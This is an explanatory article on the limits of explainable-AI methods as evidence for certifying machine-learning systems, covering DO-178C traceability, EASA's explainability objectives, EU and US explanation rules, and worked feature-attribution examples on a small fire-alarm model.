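# Explainable AI and its limits as evidence for safety certification

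## What an explanation of a model is, and why certifiers want one

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the set of methods meant to explain why a machine-learning model produced an output. Banks, hospitals and carmakers have uses for these methods. Engineers in aviation and other high-stakes industries would like to use them for the harder task of giving regulators evidence that a system is safe.

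A model here is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights. A bank's model might take an applicant's income, debts and years in the current job and produce a score, with the bank refusing the loan if the score is below some cut-off. Engineers do not set the weights by hand. They supply past cases with known outcomes, choose the general form of the function (its architecture), and define a loss function, a formula that turns the gap between the model's output and the known outcome into a single number. A training program then repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce this number.

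A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products, and applies a fixed rule such as replacing a negative total with zero. With two inputs and this rule, a unit computes max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), where w₁, w₂ and b all come from training. One unit is easy to follow, but a network that handles camera images has millions of weights, and hardly any of them individually represents something an engineer would recognise, such as a runway edge. The code that runs the network is short and readable, but it amounts to instructions to multiply and add, and the same code could run a network that finds pedestrians or one that finds tumours. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018) note in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* that training changes values in memory and leaves the code unchanged.

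One way around the difficulty is to use an inherently interpretable model, one simple enough that a person can read its workings directly. An example is a lending scorecard that adds twenty points for a steady job and subtracts thirty for a missed payment. The other way is to keep the network and produce a post-hoc explanation, an account of its output that a separate procedure generates after training, without changing the model. Many post-hoc explanations are feature attributions, which give each input feature a number for its share in one output, such as −30 for debt and +12 for income. An attribution can look just like the scorecard, but the scorecard is the model's actual computation, so only the attribution can be wrong about how the model reached its output.

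Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation concerns one output, such as why a credit model rejected a particular applicant. A global explanation concerns the whole model, such as whether more debt lowers the score for every applicant. The rejected applicant wants a local explanation. A certifier cannot rely on local explanations alone, because each covers only one input and the certifier has to approve the model for every input it may meet within its operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which a system is approved to work.

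Early expert systems hardly had this problem, because people wrote their rules. MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing blood infections, could explain a diagnosis by listing the rules it had applied. By the 1990s researchers were trying to extract comparable rules from trained neural networks. The problem became pressing after 2012, when deep networks (those with many layers) began to beat hand-engineered programs at recognising images and then at many other tasks. In 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, started a four-year programme called Explainable AI, which did much to establish XAI as a named field. Its goal was models that human users could understand and appropriately trust, without much loss of accuracy. Such users need to decide whether to rely on a particular output, whereas a certifier has to decide whether anyone should have the system at all.

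### Convincing explanations and correct ones

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan, and a post-hoc method attributes the refusal mainly to the applicant's debt. The explanation has plausibility, meaning that it looks right to a person, because heavy debt is the reason a loan officer would have given. An engineer then tests the model and finds that halving the debt barely changes the score, while changing the applicant's postcode turns the refusal into an approval. The explanation's faithfulness, the degree to which it describes what the model computed, is therefore low.

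The engineer runs a second method on the same refusal, which gives the largest share to years in the current job. Agreement, the degree to which different methods give the same explanation for one output of one model, is low. She goes back to the first method and raises the applicant's income by ten dollars, and the top feature changes from debt to postcode. She retrains the model on the same records from a different random starting point, and the top feature changes again. Stability, the degree to which one method's explanation stays the same under small changes to the input or a retraining of the model, is also low.

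These four properties are not interchangeable. Two methods can agree because they share a flaw. A method that attributed every refusal to debt would be perfectly stable but useless. Instability is not always a defect of the method either, because if the retrained model relies less on postcode, a faithful explanation should change. The explanation an assessor most needs to see may be an implausible one, since a refusal attributed to postcode is a sign that the model has picked up something nobody wanted. People easily accept plausibility as proof of faithfulness because they can judge plausibility at a glance, while checking faithfulness takes experiments on the model.

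### How regulators approve conventional aircraft software

Certification is a regulator's formal finding that a product meets the safety rules. For software in civil aircraft, the central document is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, published in 2011. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), trace the series back to 1982. Since its 1992 revision, the series has assigned software an assurance level based on the worst effect a malfunction could have on the aircraft, from Level A, the most critical, to Level E, which carries no objectives. More critical levels require stricter evidence. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes the guidance as a set of objectives, activities that can satisfy them, and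 descriptions of the evidence that they have been met.

Regulators want a catastrophic failure condition to be so unlikely that nobody expects it in the whole operational life of an aircraft type. The usual figure is one in a billion per flight hour, which Rushby (2011) derives in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has ten systems with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions apiece, none of those 100 conditions should occur in the 10⁷ hours, so each can have a probability of at most about 10⁻⁹ per hour. A billion hours is roughly 114,000 years, which is too long to confirm the figure by flying a single aircraft.

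DO-178C therefore has developers show that the software is correct instead. Holloway's *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* spells out the reasoning, which the standard leaves implicit. Safety engineers first work out everything the software must do for the aircraft to be safe and write it down as requirements. The argument depends on those requirements being complete. If they are, software that meets them is safe enough, and the software team can concentrate on meeting them.

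Under DO-178C, engineers refine requirements into code in small steps. In an invented example, a horn warns pilots who are about to land with the wheels up. The system requirement is that the crew get a warning in time. The high-level software requirement might be that the horn sounds below 500 feet unless the landing gear is locked down. Engineers refine this into a low-level requirement, which must be precise enough for a programmer to write the source code with no further information: if altitude is less than 500 and gear-locked is false, set horn to on. The programmer writes that if-statement, and a compiler turns it into the executable code that runs on the aircraft.

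At each step somebody records which item came from which, and this record is called a trace. In Aravantinos and Diehl's example, an engineer typically writes the trace by hand as a comment above a function, giving the identifier of a requirement. Traces are useful because they can be checked in both directions. The check can find requirements with no code, which someone probably forgot to implement, and code with no requirement, which is unnecessary at best and at worst does something nobody asked for.

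Reviewers and testers then check the same chain. Reviewers compare each level of requirements with the one above, and the code with the low-level requirements. At the higher assurance levels, someone other than the author must do some of these checks. Testers write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. Holloway lists the coverage required at each level. Level D requires no coverage measurement. Level C requires every statement to run at least once, and for the horn, one test with the aircraft low and the gear up is enough. Level B requires every decision to come out both ways, so the tester adds a test in which the horn stays silent. Level A requires a demonstration that each condition affects the outcome by itself, which takes three tests of the horn, one low with the gear up, one high with the gear up, and one low with the gear locked down. If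 requirements-based tests leave some code unexercised, that code may not correspond to any requirement, and the team has to find out why it is there.

Under DO-178C, verification is more than testing, and testing alone cannot show the absence of errors, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026). *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) warns against drawing conclusions about software quality from anything short of testing every possible input. That is feasible for the horn, whose 16-bit altitude reading and one switch make 131,072 combinations, but rarely for anything larger. Reading the code, and knowing why each line is there, lets engineers use a finite set of tests to support a claim about inputs that nobody tried. For example,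 a reviewer who sees "less than 500" knows that the horn behaves the same at 347 feet as at 348 without testing either.

### The link that breaks

Valentin and colleagues study a network that finds the runway in camera images. It takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and estimates the position of four runway keypoints. The top of the chain changes little from the horn example. An engineer can still write a high-level requirement, for example that errors stay below two pixels, since on a typical approach a larger error may put the aircraft's estimated position off by hundreds of metres. The bottom of the chain also remains, because the product is still executable code.

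Aravantinos and Diehl argue that engineers generally cannot refine a high-level requirement such as "find the runway" into low-level ones for a neural network, and that the reason lies more in the task than in the technology. If engineers could break the task into steps precise enough to program, they could program it and would not need a network. They use networks for tasks where decades of attempts at that breakdown have produced worse results. So no low-level requirement specifies what any particular weight should be, and a reviewer who looks at a weight of 0.0173 has nothing to compare it with.

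The other checks weaken along with the trace. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree, so one test case can achieve 100 per cent structural coverage. Structural coverage, which exposed unexplained code in the horn, is therefore not useful here. Exhaustive testing is impossible because, with 256 levels for each of three colours, the number of possible 224-by-224 images has more than 362,000 digits.

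A neural network whose weights no longer change will, in a properly controlled implementation, return the same output for the same input every time, so people are mistaken when they describe the trouble as randomness, as they sometimes do. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that such outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) correctly quotes CoDANN II, a report on neural networks in aviation, as saying that "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic", but it goes too far when it treats a network's output as non-deterministic by design. The reason for believing that the requirement holds has become statistical. It is now a success rate on a sample of images, whereas for the horn it was a line of code that anyone could read.

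Aravantinos and Diehl propose a partial solution, which is to trace the training data, architecture and training settings in place of the low-level requirements. For example, "urban streets" becomes a list that includes one-way streets and roundabouts, and engineers link each training image to an item on the list. This is useful because it would reveal gaps in the data, such as a lack of roundabout images. But knowing how the weights were produced doesn't tell engineers what the weights compute.

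That gap matters because a model can score well for a bad reason. In a well-known case from the 2010s, an image classifier appeared to recognise horses, but researchers who mapped which pixels drove its output found that it relied on a copyright tag that appeared on many of the horse pictures. A test set drawn from the same collection would have the same tags, so more testing on such images would have raised confidence in the classifier without exposing the problem.

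Certifiers would understandably want more explanation of models. *Explainable AI* (2026) compares explanation to structural inspection and presents it as a possible route to formal certification, because it can show why a model behaves as it does as well as how often it succeeds. But the comparison makes post-hoc methods seem more direct than they are. An inspector examines the girder itself, whereas an assessor reading a heat map examines the output of another procedure and has to establish separately that it is faithful to the model.

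The existing software rules don't forbid the attempt. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that both the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept DO-178C as one means of compliance among possible others, and that both have issued initial guidance on AI. EASA's guidance on airborne software, *AMC 20-115D* (2017), lets an applicant propose an alternative that ensures an equivalent level of software safety. A substitute has to satisfy the intent of the objective it replaces, but the standard seldom states that intent, a problem Rushby identified in the previous edition, DO-178B. His example is the Level A coverage test. Its apparent purpose is to ensure thorough testing, but it also forces engineers to write detailed requirements and exposes code that no test can reach. A replacement that ensured only thorough testing would lose those other benefits.

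To replace the missing trace between requirement and code, an explanation of a trained network would have to show that what the network computes serves the requirement, and that the network does nothing else that could cause harm. It would also have to give an assessor grounds for extending the test results to untested images. A heat map that highlights the runway in one photograph, if it is faithful, helps show only that the computation serves the requirement for that photograph.

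## Finding out what the rules require of an explanation

An engineer who wants to submit that heat map as evidence has to know which requirement it must meet. For European aviation, the fullest answer so far is Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, which covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. The paper has no legal force, and EASA presents it as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance. But EASA may refer to it when setting the terms of a certification project, so a company applying for approval (the applicant) has good reason to follow it.

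EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how a system produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. What is suitable depends on the audience, so EASA wrote two sets of objectives. The first, for "development and post-ops" explainability, covers developers and certifiers, who want to know how inputs lead to outputs, where the model starts to fail and whether training left it with a bias. It also covers investigators, who want much the same information after an accident. The second, for "operational" explainability, covers pilots and air traffic controllers, whom EASA calls end users. They need to anticipate what the system will do and understand what it has just done, sometimes within seconds.

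EASA sees no need for operational explanations in a fully autonomous aircraft, because nobody is there to read them, but it expects to need development explanations at every level of automation.

### What engineers, certifiers and investigators should get

Objectives EXP-01 to EXP-09 cover this group. EXP-01 requires the applicant to list everyone other than end users who will need explanations at any stage of the system's life, with their roles and expertise. EXP-02 requires the applicant to state what each of them needs. For the runway network, an investigator might need to know whether it misidentified a taxiway as the runway. EASA expects the stated needs to support at least three goals: a stronger link between input and output, the detection of bias left in the trained model, and the absence of unintended behaviours. The last is by far the hardest to support with explanations of single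 photographs.

The heat map would fall under EXP-03, in which EASA asks the applicant to identify and document methods that satisfy the needs stated under EXP-02, either for the model as a whole or for single outputs. EASA points to examples in CoDANN II for networks that process images. For the whole model, engineers can visualise the patterns that parts of the network respond to, or search for the images that activate a part most strongly. For a single output, the examples include saliency maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that most influenced that output, and local approximation, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input.

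EASA calls this material "illustrative at this point in time" and expects it to change with research. Submitting a saliency map is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to meet EXP-03. The explanation has to meet the need that the applicant wrote down under EXP-02, and a vaguely worded need is easy to satisfy.

The other six objectives have little to do with explanation in the ordinary sense. The system should indicate its confidence in each output (EXP-04). It should monitor whether its inputs are within the operational design domain (EXP-05), whether its outputs are within the specified performance limits (EXP-06) and whether its confidence is high enough (EXP-07). The recorded data should include the results of this monitoring (EXP-08), and the applicant should provide the means to record and retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards (EXP-09). EASA anticipates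 recordings that let accident investigators reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, kept in crashworthy memory if the system is airborne.

Suppose the runway network receives images of fog that its operational design domain excludes. A monitor should flag the fog, the confidence figure should drop, and the recorder should save both. An investigator would then know the network's input and output, but not why it produced that output. Engineers can at least test these functions in the usual way, by feeding the system foggy images and checking whether the alarm goes off.

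EASA also makes learning assurance, its development process for learned systems, a prerequisite for all nine objectives. It considers explainability impractical without the confidence in performance that this process provides. An applicant therefore can't offer explanations in place of evidence that the model works.

### What pilots and controllers should get

EASA considers the existing rules on cockpit design sufficient for systems that only augment what a person sees, such as a display that highlights nearby traffic. The additional objectives start with systems that help someone decide, and EASA's examples include an assistant that recommends where to divert a flight. EASA proposes five attributes for judging the explanations such systems give.

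- **Understandability.** The explanation should be clear and unambiguous, and the crew should be able to take it in while doing their job (EXP-11).
- **Relevance.** The pilot should be able to use it to judge whether the recommendation is appropriate (EXP-12). It might give the goal, the weight of each factor, or the source of the weather data.
- **Level of abstraction.** The amount of detail should suit the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the user's general trust in the system (EXP-13). Where the system allows customisation, users should be able to adjust the detail themselves (EXP-14).
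- **Timeliness.** The applicant should decide when the explanation appears (EXP-15), and users should be able to ask for more (EXP-16). If a system can lower the landing gear, the crew should hear about it beforehand, because it changes how the aircraft flies. In an emergency the explanation may have to wait.
- **Validity.** For each output that matters to the task, the applicant should ensure that the explanation is valid (EXP-17).

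EXP-10 comes before these objectives and has the applicant work out which outputs need explaining. Two further objectives deal with the monitors. End users should have procedures for handling the alarms (EXP-18) and should learn of unsafe operating conditions in time to act (EXP-19).

EASA says it will develop all five attributes through objectives and anticipated means of compliance, which are ways of meeting an objective that it expects to accept. It does this at length for the first four, but gives validity only one sentence and no anticipated means of compliance. "Valid" most naturally means faithful, but an applicant could also take it to mean that the explanation is up to date or doesn't contradict the recommendation. Neither of the paper's two chapters on explainability contains a test of faithfulness.

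That omission matters because an explanation can have the other four attributes and still be wrong. For example, the diversion assistant might recommend an airport and display "lowest crosswind" in large type, well before the crew must decide. The crew can understand this, use it and read it in time. But if the model recommended that airport because most flights in its training data diverted there, the explanation misleads them, and the well-designed display makes it more convincing.

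The objective on validity also covers only explanations for end users. The objectives for certifiers have no equivalent, although EASA lets applicants use the same methods for both. An assessor can still ask for evidence of faithfulness under EXP-03, because the definition of explainability includes the word "reliable", and because a method that misdescribes a model can't be trusted to detect bias in it and so doesn't satisfy the need stated under EXP-02. Assessors should ask for this evidence, since some saliency methods have failed quite simple tests of faithfulness. But the assessor and the applicant would have to agree on a test themselves, and another pair might agree on an easier one.

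### The limit on assurance levels

EASA restricts how critical a learned component may be. For supervised learning, in which the training data include the right answers, it will at first accept no component at Level A or B. Airborne components must therefore be at Level C, where a failure might reduce safety margins and add to the crew's workload, or below. For unsupervised learning, which uses data without answers, the highest level allowed is D. EASA set these limits because experience is limited and it doesn't yet have means of compliance for some of the harder objectives at the highest levels. It intends to revisit them as experience grows.

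The limit is slightly stricter for air traffic software on the ground, which has its own scale. The limit excludes software assurance level 2, which EASA's comparison of the scales places alongside airborne Level C.

Designers of conventional systems can sometimes assign a component a lower assurance level because an independent component would also have to fail to endanger anyone. EASA does not allow this reduction for items within machine-learning components. A network that guided an airliner down in fog would almost certainly exceed the limit on criticality, and its makers could not bring it under that limit by adding a backup.

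A backup can make up for a missing explanation, however, so an unexplained model isn't automatically barred from approval. Under EASA's objectives on safety risk mitigation, the applicant considers whether it has sufficiently covered the explainability and learning assurance objectives. If not, it can add protection, such as a monitor that disconnects the network and switches to a traditional system. EASA doesn't allow this for gaps in the safety assessment itself. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is stricter. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it calls black-box systems, whose processing nobody can understand or track, unsuitable for safety systems, air traffic control and maintenance.

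### Where the aviation rules stand

EASA has started to turn the concept paper into regulation. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. According to its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the rulemaking builds on Issue 2 of the concept paper. Issue 2 does not explain how to show validity, so the rules could omit this too. EASA told Halldale that the proposal also limits criticality at first and bars systems from continuing to learn in operation.

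EASA's first proposal is general and doesn't yet connect to the rules for particular parts of aviation. A second proposal is meant to make that connection, and *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025) gave 2026 as its planned date. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that the second proposal was still to come, and that EASA had yet to publish its responses to comments on the first, whose comment period closed in March.

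EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The proposal extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error; symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge; and advanced automation, where the human may be remote or absent.

The industry standard is also unfinished. EUROCAE and SAE International, an American engineering society, are writing ED-324/ARP6983 to cover the development and assurance of aeronautical systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* lists it as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and use cases are due in mid-2027.

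A paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific regulators in September gives some idea of the agency's current emphasis. Among the questions it suggests authorities ask applicants, explanations are grouped with alerts and training under the human role, while the questions on AI assurance cover data, performance, generalisation and robustness. The paper also covers AI-based tools that companies use in their own work. If someone relies on a tool's output in a safety-related activity without independently verifying it, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. Explanation software need not be AI, but the same principle applies equally well to a program that draws heat maps.

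### Credit, medicine and general law

Many systems outside aviation come under the EU's AI Act. One reason for the law, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, is that people often can't find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether someone has been unfairly disadvantaged. Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to interpret its output correctly, given the interpretation tools available, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Neither article prescribes a particular kind of explanation.

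The European Union has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products under the EU's harmonised safety legislation. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU has mainly given itself more time.

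The EU AI Act affects aircraft indirectly. Its Article 108 changed the basic law on aviation safety so that future aviation rules on AI safety components must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA responded with NPA 2025-07.

Article 86 gives anyone whom a decision significantly and adversely affects the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that relied on most kinds of stand-alone high-risk system, including credit scoring. The article is outside the chapter on high-risk requirements, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) notes that the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 has not changed. The right therefore appears to apply already, more than a year before the duties that would help a bank to honour it.

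Europeans had a related right before the AI Act. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to a fully automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. Because the explanation must describe what was actually applied, it must be faithful as well as clear, though the court left open how anyone should check this. If a company claims that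 the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

American credit law is older and more exact. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal, and a lender can't just reply that the score was too low. Under the official commentary, the reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, even if the applicant won't see how they relate to creditworthiness (its example is the age of a car). The lender must therefore give the faithful reason even when a more plausible one is available.

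The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons from a scorecard. Both select the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below average, but one uses the average of applicants who narrowly passed and the other uses the average of all applicants. The choice of average can change the main reason. Suppose an applicant scores 10 points for debt and 20 for income. Applicants who narrowly passed average 25 for debt and 30 for income, so the applicant falls short by 15 points on debt and 10 on income, and debt is the main reason. All applicants average 28 and 45, so the shortfalls are 18 and 25, and income is the main reason. Two lenders with the same scorecard could therefore give different main reasons for the same refusal, and both would comply. The comparison group is a baseline, the reference against which a method measures the effect of a feature.

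The lender may use another method if its results are substantially similar, but a neural network doesn't assign separate points to debt and income that the lender could compare. In a 2022 circular, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned that post-hoc explanations of such models are approximations, that lenders must be able to validate their accuracy, and that this may be impossible for less interpretable models. The bureau has since withdrawn much of its guidance from those years, but the statute itself requires lenders to give specific reasons.

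In medicine, an explanation can determine whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a product at all. Under a 2016 law, some software that advises clinicians is not regulated as a medical device if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely primarily on them. For AI that does count as a device, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published transparency principles in 2024. Under these principles, manufacturers should communicate a device's intended use, development and performance and, "when available", its logic. The qualifier implies that a device may reach patients even if no one can explain how it arrives at its outputs. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices also does not require any particular explanation method for approval.

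*ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025*, an international technical specification on explainability, describes methods and relates them to the objectives of different stakeholders over a system's life cycle, so it is useful for writing the lists under EXP-01 to EXP-03. It offers guidance on choosing an approach but does not set a threshold that the resulting explanation must meet.

### Methods and results

| Rule | Method | Result |
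|---|---|---|
| EASA, EXP-03 | The applicant chooses and documents it | Satisfies the needs the applicant stated |
| EASA, EXP-04 to EXP-09 | Open | Working confidence indications, monitors and recordings |
| EASA, EXP-17 | Open | A valid explanation, with no means of showing it |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Open | People can interpret the output correctly |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Open | A clear and meaningful explanation of the decision |
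| GDPR, after C-203/22 | Open, but a bare formula fails | An intelligible account of what was actually done |
| US Regulation B | Two examples, or anything with similar results | The actual principal reasons |
| FDA principles for AI devices | Open | Largely open: the logic "when available" |
| *ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025* | A range of methods to choose from | Open |

None of these rules requires a particular method, and there is a good case for that. If EASA had required saliency maps in 2024, applicants would now be producing them whether or not they were faithful to the model. But a rule that leaves the method open has to state clearly what result it requires. The clearest statements about accuracy come from credit and data protection law, which deal with one person's refusal at a time. Certifiers need assurance about more than single cases, but EASA asks for validity without saying how to measure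 it.

The applicant and the assessor will have to supply the measure. For the runway network, they might agree that covering the pixels a heat map marks as decisive must shift the estimated runway position by more than two pixels in at least 95 per cent of test images. These figures are invented, and covering pixels has its own problems, but an explanation could fail such a requirement, while it is much harder to see how one could fail EXP-17 as written.

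## Computing feature attributions: five methods on one small model

EASA leaves the choice of explanation method to the applicant, so an assessor has to know what a method's numbers mean before deciding whether they satisfy a stated need. Most common methods produce feature attributions, and they can give different numbers for the same output even when applied correctly. This section shows how by applying five methods to a model small enough to work through by hand.

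Suppose a fire alarm takes a smoke reading, x₁, and a heat reading, x₂, and computes a score:

f = min(x₁ + 2·x₂, 2)

The model adds the smoke reading (x₁) to twice the heat reading (x₂) and caps the score at 2. A neural network with one unit can do this. The unit computes max(0, 2 − x₁ − 2·x₂), and the network subtracts the result from 2. The current readings are 1 for smoke and 2 for heat, so the sum is 5 and the score is 2. The baseline is no smoke and no heat, (0, 0), where the score is 0.

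### Gradient saliency

The gradient is the rate at which the score changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay the same. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to explain networks that classify images. The saliency of feature i is the size of the gradient at the input:

sᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

Software computes the gradients for all the pixels in one backward pass through the network, using much the same procedure that adjusts the weights in training. The brightest pixels on the heat map are those where a small change would affect the score most.

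Increasing the smoke reading from 1 to 1.01 raises the alarm's sum from 5 to 5.01, but the score stays at 2. A slight change in heat doesn't affect the score either, so the gradients are (0, 0).

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) treats this kind of result as a defect. It argues that if an input differs from the baseline in only one feature, and the score differs too, that feature must get a nonzero attribution. Gradients break this rule where the score has levelled off. But (0, 0) is the correct answer for an engineer who wants to know whether slight sensor noise could change the score. It doesn't explain why the score is 2 rather than 0, or show how far the readings would have to fall before the score changed.

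### Occlusion

Occlusion removes one feature at a time and records how far the score falls:

oᵢ = f(x) − f(x with feature i at its baseline value)

Zeiler and Fergus introduced occlusion for image networks in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). They slid a grey square across each picture and recorded the network's output at every position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian". When the ball was still visible, the network's top answer became "tennis ball".

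For the alarm, removing smoke gives f(0, 2) = min(4, 2) = 2, so the score doesn't fall. Removing heat gives f(1, 0) = min(1, 2) = 1, a fall of 1. The attribution is therefore (0, 1), which correctly gives the fall in score if either sensor failed and read zero.

The two numbers add up to 1, although the score is 2. Smoke gets no credit, even though it keeps the score at 1 when heat is removed. Redundancy can make this worse. If smoke were 2 instead of 1, either reading alone would produce the full score, and occlusion would give (0, 0) for an alarm at its maximum.

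### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values avoid this problem by removing features in combination as well as singly. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among players who had earned it together. In a model, the features are the players. Start at the baseline, switch the features to their actual values one at a time, and credit each with the change in score when its turn comes. Then average over every possible order. The formula is

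φᵢ = Σ (|S|!·(d − |S| − 1)!/d!) · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

Here d is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i. The score v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the d features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The alarm has only two orders.

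| Order | Credit to smoke | Credit to heat |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke, then heat | f(1, 0) − f(0, 0) = 1 | f(1, 2) − f(1, 0) = 1 |
| Heat, then smoke | f(1, 2) − f(0, 2) = 0 | f(0, 2) − f(0, 0) = 2 |
| Average | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The shares add up to 2, the difference between the score and the baseline score, a property called completeness. Shapley values also satisfy symmetry, so two features with interchangeable effects get equal shares, and the null-feature property, so a feature that never changes the score gets zero. The last property is linearity, which means, for example, that if an engineer averages two alarm models, each feature's share in the combined model is the average of its shares in the two.

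Shapley proved that only one method of division has all four properties. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proved a similar result for a broad class of attribution methods and named its version SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations. One of its conditions is consistency: if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, that feature's share must not fall.

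These proofs are a good reason to use Shapley values to divide up a score, but they don't show that an assessor needs the score divided up. They also assume v(S) is already defined, so they don't settle how to remove a feature. The alarm has one obvious baseline, but SHAP software usually replaces removed features with values from a sample of other cases and averages the results. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a comparison of methods at their default settings, used 100 such background cases.

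The other difficulty is the amount of computation. An exact calculation needs a score for every subset of the d features, or 2ᵈ scores. That means four scores for the alarm and about a million for a model with 20 features. If each pixel of a 224-by-224 runway image is a feature, the number of subsets has more than 15,000 digits.

Software often samples random feature orders and averages over those. The typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders, so halving the error takes four times as many orders. Models built from decision trees don't need sampling, because the TreeSHAP algorithm calculates their exact values in a time that grows with T·L·D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree and D the depth. For 100 trees with 64 leaves each and a depth of six, that product is only 230,400.

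### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients as a cheaper way to get completeness from a neural network. The method follows a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, averages each feature's gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has moved:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

At a fraction α of the way from (0, 0) to (1, 2), smoke is α and heat is 2α, so the alarm's sum is 5α. The sum reaches 2 when α is 0.4. The gradients are 1 for smoke and 2 for heat up to that point, and both are zero after it, so their averages over the whole line are 0.4 and 0.8. Multiplying these averages by the changes in smoke and heat, which are 1 and 2, gives attributions of (0.4, 1.6).

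Software replaces the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5 per cent, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation network. Completeness provides a check. With seven equal steps, only two of the points on the alarm's line have a sum below 2, and the result is (0.29, 1.14). These add up to 1.43 instead of 2, so the engineer knows to use more steps. The check only finds errors in the approximation, since an attribution can add up exactly and still be a poor answer to the engineer's question.

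The number of steps doesn't have to grow with the number of pixels, which makes the method practical for images. But it needs gradients, so it won't work on a model that an assessor can only query.

Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients are unique, because the straight line is the only path that always treats symmetric features alike. Other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes these and proves four replacements under different sets of conditions. It also shows that the method handles functions with kinks, like the alarm's at 0.4, the same way it handles smoothed versions of them.

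### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, needs no access to the inside of the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it as a form of local approximation in which the simple model is usually linear. The software switches off random sets of features, runs the model on each altered input z, and gives more weight to the versions closest to the original. It then chooses the simple model g that minimises

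Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²)

D is the distance between z and the original input, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Ω penalises complexity, for example by limiting the explanation to ten features. The slopes of g are the feature attributions.

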